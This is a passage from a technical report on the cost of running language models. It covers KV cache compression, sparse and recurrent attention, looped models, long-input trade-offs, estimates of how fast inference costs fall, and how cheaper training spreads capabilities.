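Operators can also compress a trained model's cache by storing each entry less precisely. Singh reports that one method reaches 3 bits per entry with very little loss of quality, while 2 bits causes a modest loss that depends on the task. The speedup depends on how much of the memory traffic comes from the cache. For Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, cutting the cache from 16 bits to 2 makes decoding only 1.25 times as fast for one user, because the chip mostly reads parameters, but 4.8 times as fast with 32 users.

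Another option is to delete tokens that seem unimportant. One such method, SnapKV, keeps about a quarter of the cache and scores nearly as well as the full cache on collections of long-text tasks. But the server can't recover deleted tokens, so the model can't answer a later question that depends on a deleted passage that looked irrelevant at first. Singh notes that accuracy on such tasks falls abruptly once too little of the cache is left.

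### Reading only part of the cache

Sparse attention keeps every token but uses only some of them at each step. In DeepSeek's version, a small component called an indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, using much shorter keys and low-precision arithmetic. The model then runs normal attention on only the highest-scoring tokens, typically about 2,000. Because the cache stays complete, a token the model ignores at one step remains available at the next.

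This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not the amount of memory needed. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) finds that such methods reduce memory reads 6.6- to 32-fold with a million tokens of context. The server still has to hold the whole cache as well as the indexer's keys, so memory capacity replaces bandwidth as the main limit. The indexer also still scans every earlier token, so its computation grows quadratically with input length, though from a much lower base. It now takes more time than the attention that follows it.

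DeepSeek's latest models combine sparse attention with a different form of compression, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one cache entry, and an indexer selects up to 1,024 of these entries in the larger model, V4-Pro. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries, which is practical because a million tokens become fewer than 8,000 entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words tend to matter most and merging them would lose detail.

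With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much cache, even though it uses more parameters per token. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2 per cent of the size it would be in a typical model with eight shared sets of keys and values. Merging tokens permanently discards some detail, as deleting them does, but the model learns during training what to keep.

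### Layers with a fixed amount of memory

Linear attention, a kind of recurrent layer, does without a growing cache. If the model leaves out the exponential and uses the raw scores as shares, it can add up the tokens in a different order:

Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = q × (Σᵢ kᵢvᵢ)

In the bracket, kᵢvᵢ is a table of every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. The sum does not depend on the query, so the server can keep one running total and add each new token's table to it. For a head with 128 entries, the total has 128 × 128 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The total stays that size even after a million tokens, and the arithmetic per token also stays constant.

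However, a table of this size can keep at most 128 keys fully distinct. Beyond that, the model begins to mix up what it stored, so a purely recurrent model is poorly suited to finding one exact clause in a long contract. Newer versions learn to erase old entries selectively, which uses the space better but does not enlarge it.

Developers therefore often mix the two types of layer. *Minima-KV* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers and uses full attention in every fourth one. The model stores 65,536 bytes per token, a quarter of what full attention in every layer would need. Its 48 recurrent layers add about 78 megabytes per request, as much as the cache of 1,200 tokens. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) gives the general rule that a model with full attention in a fraction f of its layers needs about f times the cache of one with full attention throughout, plus a fixed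 amount. The cache and the arithmetic still grow in the same way as the input gets longer, but both are smaller.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares the cache sizes that 15 designs need for a million tokens. The sizes range from 328 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 70B to about 2 gigabytes for Jet-Nemotron-2B, which is also a far smaller model. Most of the difference comes from using full attention in fewer layers and compressing what those layers store.

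### What a million tokens still cost

Open-weight models released in 2026 show how much these remedies help in practice. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) uses their published designs to calculate how much each one stores and reads, and estimates the time per decoding step on a B200. The last column below compares the estimated time for a step at a million tokens with the time at a very short context. The first row applies the same method to Llama 3 70B, which Meta did not build for inputs this long.

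| Model | Attention | Cache for a million tokens | Read for each new token | Decoding time relative to a short context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Full in 80 layers | 328 GB | 328 GB | about 380 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Full in 23 layers | 47 GB | 47 GB | about 54 times |
| MiniMax-M3 | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers | 137 GB | 21 GB | about 40 times |
| Kimi K3 | Full in 24 layers, compressed | 14 GB | 14 GB | about 17 times |
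| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Compressed and mostly sparse | 5 GB | 0.7 GB | about 3 times |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume batches large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy while the chip processes the parameters. Real services will often have to use smaller batches for long inputs, because the caches fill the memory. A model can also read fairly little data and still need a lot of memory, as MiniMax-M3 does. Even so, the best recent design has cut the penalty for a million tokens of context from a factor of hundreds to about three.

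Google's prices also rose with prompt length. In 2025 it charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $2.50 and $15 on longer ones. Llama 3 70B would need about ten times as much arithmetic per input token for an input of a million tokens as for one of a few thousand. Google's surcharge was much smaller, which suggests that its model used a form of attention that needs less computation, that users with short prompts covered part of the cost of long ones, or both.

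Providers also charge less for input that is already in the cache, for example when a user asks a second question about the same document. GMI Cloud's *KV Cache Optimization for LLM Inference*, a cloud vendor's blog post, puts the discount at 80 to 90 per cent. A discount of that size is plausible because copying a cache is much faster than recomputing it. Copying a 33-gigabyte cache from a server's ordinary memory to a chip takes about half a second over a standard link, while recomputing it for Llama 3 70B takes 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 12 seconds on one B200 at full speed. In an agent session where 95 per cent of the input is in the cache, the discount would reduce the input bill by 76 to 86 per cent. It does not apply to a document that the provider's servers have not processed before, and the provider still has to store the cache between requests.

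### Accuracy on long inputs

A model can process a long input efficiently without using it well. *OpenAttention* (2026) tested both abilities on long-text tasks, with 100 examples per task. With full attention, average accuracy fell from 87.1 per cent at 16,000 tokens to 78.0 per cent at 96,000. The model had every token available at both lengths, so saving memory or computation did not cause the drop.

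The same experiment included a sparse method that read only 3 per cent of the cache. Its accuracy was 87.5 per cent at the shorter length and 78.1 per cent at the longer one, about the same as with full attention. Nearly all of the reading was therefore unnecessary on these tasks, but skipping it did not prevent accuracy from falling at the longer length. Three other sparse methods that read the same share scored only 28 to 40 per cent at 96,000 tokens, so accuracy depends heavily on which tokens a method reads. A user who can pick out the relevant 16,000 tokens beforehand may get a better answer at a lower cost.

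## Why do long inputs strain models that rely on computation at run time?

Every method that replaces training with computation at run time becomes more expensive to run as the input gets longer. A larger model does more arithmetic on each token it reads. Each reasoning token attends to the whole input, each repeated sample reads the input's cache again, and a looped model normally stores keys and values for the input on every pass. Extra samples and longer reasoning mainly make responses slower and more expensive, but loops can make the cache too large for the server to hold.

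### A 100,000-token input

Suppose Llama 3 70B, the example from the previous section, reads 100,000 tokens and then generates 10,000 reasoning tokens. Reading takes 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about half of it for attention. Generating the reasoning tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for the same number of tokens after a short question.

| What the model does | FLOP | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
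| Reads the input | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 33 GB |
| Then reasons once | 4 × 10¹⁵ more | 36 GB |
| Or reasons 100 times, after reading the input once | 4 × 10¹⁷ more | 361 GB if all answers share the input's cache |
| Reads and reasons once, running every layer four times | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ in total | 144 GB if each loop keeps its own cache |

Reasoning takes longer than its FLOP count suggests. On eight B200 chips at full speed, reading the input takes about 1.5 seconds. Generating the 10,000 reasoning tokens takes at least 27 seconds, even though it requires less than a sixth of the arithmetic, because memory traffic limits decoding speed.

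Generating a hundred answers together takes more than nine minutes if the server fetches the input's cache separately for each one. Software can cut this to about a minute by fetching a shared cache once per step for all the answers. Storing a separate copy of the cache for each answer would take 3.6 terabytes, more than twice the server's memory.

Long inputs also strengthen the case for small, overtrained models, because every token a model reads adds to its lifetime use. In the earlier example of models with equal loss, the 35-billion-parameter model became cheaper than the 70-billion-parameter one after 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles inputs of 100,000 tokens reaches that total after 25 million requests.

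### Evidence that reasoning can still replace training

The only direct evidence on long inputs is a single comparison by Ruiloba Portilla, based on results from Artificial Analysis's long-context test, which asks questions that require reasoning over long texts. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score. That is close to the factor of 14 for short science questions, so using more tokens still seems to make up for less training compute when the input is long.

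The factor of ten is very rough. Each range of training compute spans a factor of ten, so two models in neighbouring ranges could differ by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a hundredfold. The scores are averages of the five best results in each group, and this comparison has the same weaknesses as the one on science questions.

The comparison also counts only the tokens that the models generated, not the computation needed to read the input. In the 70B example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 generated tokens raises the total arithmetic by only 14 per cent, because most of the arithmetic goes into reading the input. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it 2.6-fold and nearly doubles the cache. Generating ten times as many tokens can therefore increase computation a little or a lot, but the user always waits about ten times as long for the reasoning.

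### The dispute over looped models

A looped model does its extra work inside the network instead of writing it out as text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way to avoid lengthening the context. The paper's 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model runs its layers four times, and it matched ordinary models with about 4 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In *LoopCoder-v2* (June 2026), Yang and colleagues object that ordinary looping multiplies both the time per token and the cache size by the number of loops.

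Whether loops or reasoning takes up more of the cache depends on the length of the input. Reasoning adds to the cache only for the tokens it generates, while loops enlarge the cache for every token, including the input. Three extra loops store as much as 1,500 reasoning tokens would for a 500-token question, and as much as 300,000 would for a 100,000-token input. These figures apply only if the loops add passes to the model. If they replace separate layers, as in the main experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues, the cache stays about the same size.

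Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LoopKV* that the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro stores 768 kibibytes per token, four times what the same layers would store without loops. Llama 3 70B, which has about fifty times as many parameters, stores 320 kibibytes per token. Part of the difference comes from grouped-query attention, which Llama uses and Ouro does not.

Looped models can still benefit from written reasoning. When Yang and colleagues trained their two-loop model to reason in text, its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 35.4 to 62.3 per cent. A model that uses both methods has to store long reasoning as well as the cache from each loop.

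### Running the loops in parallel

LoopCoder-v2 uses a remedy from ByteDance's *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). All the loops run at once to save time. Each later loop adds the newest token to the previous loop's result for the preceding token. Only the first loop stores keys and values for the whole text, which saves memory. Later loops read that cache and keep their own keys and values for just the latest 64 tokens. A learned gate sets how much weight each source gets.

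Yang and colleagues give formulas for the resources that looping requires. Wu and colleagues measured them on a mixture-of-experts model with 680 million active parameters as it served four requests of 5,000 tokens each. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Version | Score | Time per token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loop | 34.7 | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Two ordinary loops | 39.7 | 9.4 ms | 560 MB |
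| Two parallel loops | 39.6 | 5.9 ms | 560 MB |
| Two parallel loops, shared cache | 36.2 | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Two parallel loops, shared cache and 64-token window | 39.7 | 4.9 ms | 284 MB |

The full remedy kept the whole benefit of the second loop and added almost no time or memory. In the 70B example, three extra loops of this kind would add about 63 megabytes to the cache instead of 98 gigabytes. Reading the input would still take four times the arithmetic. Nobody has published results for this design with inputs of 100,000 tokens.

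More loops do not reliably help. Yang and colleagues' model got worse with a third loop, and its average score fell again with a fourth. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, found a possible reason in experiments at Meta. The token's own vector and the previous loop's result can differ greatly in size, so the larger one dominates the sum when the model adds them. Scaling them to the same size and mixing them in controlled proportions recovered most of the lost quality in models of up to a billion parameters. Their preferred version keeps a separate cache for each loop, which gives up the memory savings, but a version with a shared cache came close in quality.

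### Keeping only the last loop's cache

Another remedy is to have every loop use the keys and values from the final loop. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs all four caches while it processes the prompt, since sharing them at that stage lowered its score by more than 10 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. During decoding, however, keeping only the last loop's cache lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on GSM8K and by 2 points on MATH-500, a harder set.

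Later tests with longer answers contradict the second finding. Zhou and colleagues found that the same shortcut lowered the MATH-500 score of Ouro's reasoning version by 44.4 points when the model generated up to 8,000 tokens. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a similar problem in another looped model, whose predictions drifted further from those of the full cache over 4,096 tokens. The shortcut is therefore unsafe for long reasoning in models like these.

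Some looped models tolerate sharing a cache between loops. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, tested seven models on language benchmarks. Sharing lowered the score of Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, from 41.0 to 40.5, but lowered that of the smaller Ouro from 54.6 to 25.2. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops at random during training. This teaches a model to settle towards a stable state, so the keys and values from different loops become similar. Random loop counts were not always enough, and two of the other models needed further training before they could share a cache.

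The best evidence for long inputs comes from *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team ran part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash eight times on four GB200 chips. In this 552-billion-parameter model, a few layers store keys and values for the whole text and the other layers read them. If every layer kept a cache for every loop, the chips could not hold even one request of 128,000 tokens. With caches shared across layers and loops, they could hold 38, as many as without loops.

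The loops still made each decoding step take about four times as long and reading a prompt take about five times as much compute. Leng and colleagues tested quality only on models of up to 340 million parameters with 2,048 tokens of context. The large model had not been trained to loop, so its results show how much time and compute looping would add, but not whether it would improve the answers.

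Developers can also offset the extra memory that loops need by saving memory elsewhere in the design. *SMELT* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that runs the middle half of its layers twice but uses smaller attention heads, which keeps the cache nearly the same size. At 10²¹ FLOP, it needed 14.7 per cent less training compute than an ordinary mixture of experts to reach the same loss. In the dense models of Schwethelm and colleagues, by contrast, looping raised the loss at equal compute.

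### Ways to avoid processing the whole input each time

When many requests share an input, the simplest way to save computation is to reuse the cache. The 70B model would need seven times as much arithmetic to produce a hundred answers if it reread the 100,000 tokens for each one instead of reading them once. Reuse works well for repeated sampling or for many questions about one contract. It does not help a hospital that submits a different patient's records each time. It also fails when someone edits the beginning of a document, because every later key and value depends on the tokens before it.

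Loops also make it harder to keep caches between requests. Leng and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from AI agents with 512 requests running at once. When each loop kept its own cache, the memory filled up and the server had to delete the cache for earlier text and recompute it. The median wait for the first token was 345 seconds, versus 12 seconds when the loops shared a cache.

In retrieval, a search program picks out the passages that best match the question and gives only those to the model. If it picks 5,000 tokens out of 100,000, the 70B model needs about a thirteenth as much arithmetic to read them and reason for 10,000 tokens as it would with the full input. Retrieval suits questions whose answer is in one or two recognisable places. It fails when the important passage does not resemble the question, because the search misses it and more reasoning cannot make up for that. It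 also fails when the answer depends on the whole text, as it does when the question is whether a contract ever mentions a certain liability.

Summarising suits a long agent session where the model mostly needs to know what it has tried and decided. But whoever writes the summary has to guess which details will matter later. Tasks that depend on exact figures, legal wording or lines of code can fail if the summary omits one detail, and a mistake in the summary affects everything that follows.

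An operator can also split the input among several agents. Ten agents that read 10,000 tokens each need 44 per cent less arithmetic than one model that reads all 100,000, because each token has fewer earlier tokens to attend to. The agents can work at the same time on separate servers. This works well for tasks such as checking a thousand invoices, where each invoice can be checked separately.

Splitting the input works badly when the answer depends on connections between the parts, such as a function defined in one file and misused in another. To compare every pair of the ten parts, the agents would have to read 45 pairs, each 20,000 tokens long. That takes more than five times as much arithmetic as reading the whole input once, and could still miss a problem that involves three parts.

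### When the limit is price, memory or time

The main constraint on repeated sampling is almost always price. Because the answers are independent, an operator can spread them over more servers or generate them one after another. The hundred answers in the 70B example would occupy eight chips for one to ten minutes, which a company with one valuable question could easily afford but which would be too expensive for a free chat service.

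Memory is a hard limit when a single request does not fit on the available hardware. With the 70B model loaded, the eight-chip server has room for one request of about 4.3 million tokens, or 1.1 million with four loops that each keep a cache. A large operator can link more chips, but laptop and phone owners usually cannot add memory, even though looped models are supposed to be most useful on small devices. With 16 gigabytes of memory, Ouro's smaller version has room for at most about 17,000 tokens, while the same layers without loops could hold four times as many.

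Time is the hardest limit to reduce by spending more. Each reasoning token depends on the one before, and ordinary loops also run in sequence, so extra servers do not shorten a single chain of reasoning. Linking more chips speeds up each step until communication between them takes up most of the time. The 70B model would need about five minutes on the eight-chip server to produce one answer with 100,000 reasoning tokens. That is acceptable for an overnight contract review, but not for a conversation or for defence against an attack already under way.

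## Can a model that is costly to run be made cheap later?

A capability that is expensive to run when it first appears usually becomes much cheaper within a year or two. The two best-supported estimates are that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls between five- and thirteenfold a year. Developers achieve part of this reduction by using more compute in training, which reverses the original exchange of less training compute for more inference compute. However, the best available model has become more expensive to run over time.

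### Methods that need more training

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, divide the ways of cutting inference costs into those that reach the same quality with fewer active parameters and those that lower the cost of running each parameter. Pruning and distillation both reduce the number of parameters and need further training.

Pruning removes the least important weights from a trained model. Villalobos and Atkinson analysed a version in which the developer trains the network, sets the smallest 20 per cent of the weights to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. Repeating this ten or eleven times leaves about 10 per cent of the weights. Each round trains a smaller network than the last, so if a share x of the weights goes in each of n rounds, the total training compute, as a multiple of one ordinary run, is

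1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … = (1 − (1 − x)ⁿ) / x

With x = 0.2 and 10 per cent of the weights left, this is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The developer uses 4.5 times the training compute, and each inference then takes a tenth of the computation. In the image-recognition networks that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the largest kept their performance with about this share of their weights left, but smaller ones could not be pruned as far.

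If the result carried over to GPT-3, pruning would take an extra 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and save 3.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the savings would match the extra compute after 3.5 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per person per day, a hundred million people would reach that total in five weeks, and a million people would take nearly ten years. These figures assume chips that can skip the weights that pruning sets to zero. On chips that can't, the developer would use the compute of about eleven full training runs and save none when serving the model.

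Distillation takes compute both to generate text with the large model, often including its reasoning, and to train the small model on that text. If the large model has ten times as many parameters, generating the text takes about three quarters of the total. For example, distilling a model with 100 billion active parameters into one with 10 billion, using 100 billion tokens, takes 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Serving the small model instead of the large one saves that much compute after about 140 billion tokens, not counting the small model's earlier training.

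A developer can also train a model to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training for brevity.

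All these methods let a developer release a costly model and postpone part of the training cost until demand justifies paying to make the model cheaper to run.

### Methods that need little or no training

Lower numerical precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Rounding the weights of a finished model takes very little compute, though some developers then train the model a little further to recover lost accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the time a Rubin chip takes to read a GPT-3-sized model from 16 milliseconds to 4 milliseconds, which makes decoding cheaper even though the number of operations stays the same.

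Speculative decoding also reduces memory traffic. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would check a prompt. It accepts them up to the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. If it accepts each proposal with probability a, four proposals produce on average

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens per pass

With a = 0.8, the large model produces 3.4 tokens each time the chip reads the weights, instead of one. It processes five positions to do so, which raises its arithmetic per token by about half. The method therefore helps most when arithmetic units are idle and less when the operator already fills large batches. The only extra training is for the small model.

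Running a model on better chips can lower its cost without further training, but the operator has to buy the chips. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, which works out to an improvement of about 1.5 times a year. Better chips alone therefore explain only a small part of the fall in cost.

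### How fast has the cost of a fixed capability fallen?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress*, from a team at MIT, found a five- to tenfold annual fall, and Ruiloba Portilla found a median of 73-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the slowest of these falls, about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold.

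| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 11.5) |
| *The Price of Progress* | The same for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
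| Ruiloba Portilla | Cheapest way to reach a score on Artificial Analysis's combined index | To 2026 | 73-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |

All but Zhu multiply the price per token by the number of tokens used. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI considered only the price per token and found that it fell 9- to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* attributes part of the gap between the two estimates to Epoch AI's leaving out the number of tokens. Its own estimate also excludes 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

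Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how recently a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). For example, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at a fixed standard fell from 30 cents with an OpenAI model from January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* found a similar pattern, with a 31-fold annual fall for the highest range of GPQA scores and a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

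Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of 73-fold a year is close to Epoch AI's initial rate, so it may mostly describe score levels that models had only recently reached. It is also the least stable of the estimates. Weighting each score level by the precision of its trend raises the estimate to 32,000-fold a year, largely because of one level whose trend starts with o1, OpenAI's very expensive first reasoning model. Without that level, the weighted estimate is 27-fold a year.

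The rate of decline also depends on the type of task. Roodman and Bye report falls of 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Their overall figure of 13-fold is within the interval that *The Price of Progress* gives for AIME and just above its interval for GPQA Diamond, so the two studies' estimates are close.

Zhu's much lower figure describes the whole market, while the other studies follow the cheapest or best-value models. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, and the list price of the same model fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more for a similar price, and this improvement stopped between January and July 2026. Zhu found no clear fall in the cost per task, but this does not contradict Epoch AI's result, because Zhu's analysis covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier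 and applies token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months.

The 13-fold fall is therefore the potential saving for a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reports that Epoch AI acknowledges few customers do this. Epoch AI also warns that developers may train models specifically for the benchmarks.

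A cheap model may match an expensive one on one benchmark but not on other tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price per token. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lower on the other 14. On a test of recalling details from long inputs, Luna scored 41.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5 per cent. A customer who needs that ability has to wait longer for a cheap model than the average figures suggest.

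### Technique, competition and chips

Competition cannot lower prices much further once they are close to cost, so only better techniques and hardware can keep them falling.

*The Price of Progress* separates the effects of competition, cheaper hardware and better techniques in two steps. It first looks at models with published weights, which anyone can run, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of serving them. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all best-value models and 4.6-fold among the best-value open-weight models. The study attributes the difference, about 1.15-fold a year, to competition. It then divides the open-weight figure by 1.43, because hardware of a given performance becomes about 30 per cent cheaper each year. That leaves 3.2-fold a year for better techniques, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. On AIME, the price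 fell 11.7-fold a year among all best-value models, and the same method attributes about 2.5-fold to competition and 3.3-fold to better techniques.

The result depends on which models the analysis includes. Across all open-weight models, rather than just the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from hardware improvements alone. The team attributes this to many developers optimising for other goals, such as speed. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a three- to twelvefold annual fall for open-weight models, depending on the method.

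The threefold gain also partly reflects extra training, because *The Price of Progress* counts distillation as a better technique even though it takes compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise notes that prices have fallen partly because developers have used training compute to make inference cheaper. Nobody has measured how much of the fall this explains. If it explains a large part, prices will keep falling this fast only if developers keep increasing their training budgets.

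### Why the newest capabilities stay expensive

*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

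*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, found that the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. But the cost of a fully correct answer to any one question rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. A score of about 95 per cent costs $8 for 150 answers, and the last 3.5 points cost another $20.

List prices follow a similar pattern. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the token price of economy models halves about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show almost no trend.

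The philosopher Toby Ord argues that high inference costs will persist. According to Epoch AI's reply, he thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but somebody has to pay for every long output.

Ord also argues that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for more inference. In charts that OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

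Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often take more steps, but expects the extra cost to be short-lived because the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. In another, much smaller-scale study, a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope.

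The price data support Epoch AI's view when capability is held fixed, and Ord's view for users who always want the best model, though the support for Ord is stronger on some tests than others. *The Price of Progress* found that the best-value models' scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when cost was held constant. On AIME, spending mattered much less, and models that cost $0.10 to test did about as well as models that cost $1.00 had done three months earlier.

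Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found further evidence against a general rise in running costs relative to human labour. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubled about every three months, even among runs that met strict limits on this relative cost. However, the models may have succeeded mainly on tasks that were cheaper than others of the same length, which would make the models look cheaper to run than they are.

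### How long does a high cost hold back use?

If a capability costs X times too much today and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will become affordable in ln X / ln r years.

| Annual fall | Tenfold reduction | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73-fold (Ruiloba Portilla) | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 11 months | 22 months | 32 months |
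| 5-fold (lower figure in *The Price of Progress*) | 17 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 3-fold (better techniques alone) | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months |

These constant rates don't account for the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found. If the annual fall slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the three reductions take about 7, 16 and 32 months.

A cost ten times too high will probably delay use of a capability by six months to a year and a half, and a cost a hundred times too high by one to three years. As a rough check, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. The delay does not apply to someone whose task is already worth more than the model costs to run, such as a $100,000 job that a model can do for $50,000.

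Limited chip supply could lengthen these times. Epoch AI estimated that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If better techniques also made each task three times cheaper to run, the same capability could run about 14 times as often as a year before. But demand may grow faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. If other users follow, operators may have little reason to pass their savings on to customers.

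The estimates are least certain for tasks that take agents days or weeks. Most of the price data come from short questions, where a model can learn to skip much of its reasoning. An agent that has to run experiments, read large files or wait for test results cannot skip those steps, so its costs may fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* found a 1.7-fold annual fall for the lowest range of scores. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take more than four years.

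## Does cheaper training let more actors develop a capability?

Cheaper training lets more actors develop a capability, but fewer than the saving on the final training run suggests, because the first developer also has to pay for experiments and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning costs more when the model is expensive to run. If the saving comes from moving computation to run time, it mainly helps actors who need the capability for a limited number of tasks.

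### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model falling training costs with two functions. A developer spends i dollars on training, which buys b operations and gives a performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The function f_h depends on how much computation chips provide per dollar, and f_a depends on how well training methods turn computation into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance effect is that a given budget also buys a better model each year, and the actor with the largest budget gets the best one.

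GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price. By then the largest developers had moved on to better models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that smaller actors will follow. Governments can use that interval to have the new models tested and prepare defences. The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has an upper limit, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. Their advantage grows when they raise their budgets faster than everyone else, as they have in the past, or keep their best methods secret.

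### When cheaper training makes serving more expensive

The model leaves out serving costs. This omission is harmless when an improvement also lowers those costs, as cheaper chips do. But when a developer saves on training by using more computation per task, the extra serving cost of each task offsets part of the saving.

Suppose a capability costs either $100 million to train and $1 per task to run, or $10 million to train and $30 per task to run. This trade-off is within the range Villalobos and Atkinson give for most language tasks. The table shows how many tasks an actor can afford after paying for training.

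| Total budget | Tasks with $100 million of training | Tasks with $10 million of training |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | none | 67,000 |
| $60 million | none | 1.7 million |
| $200 million | 100 million | 6.3 million |

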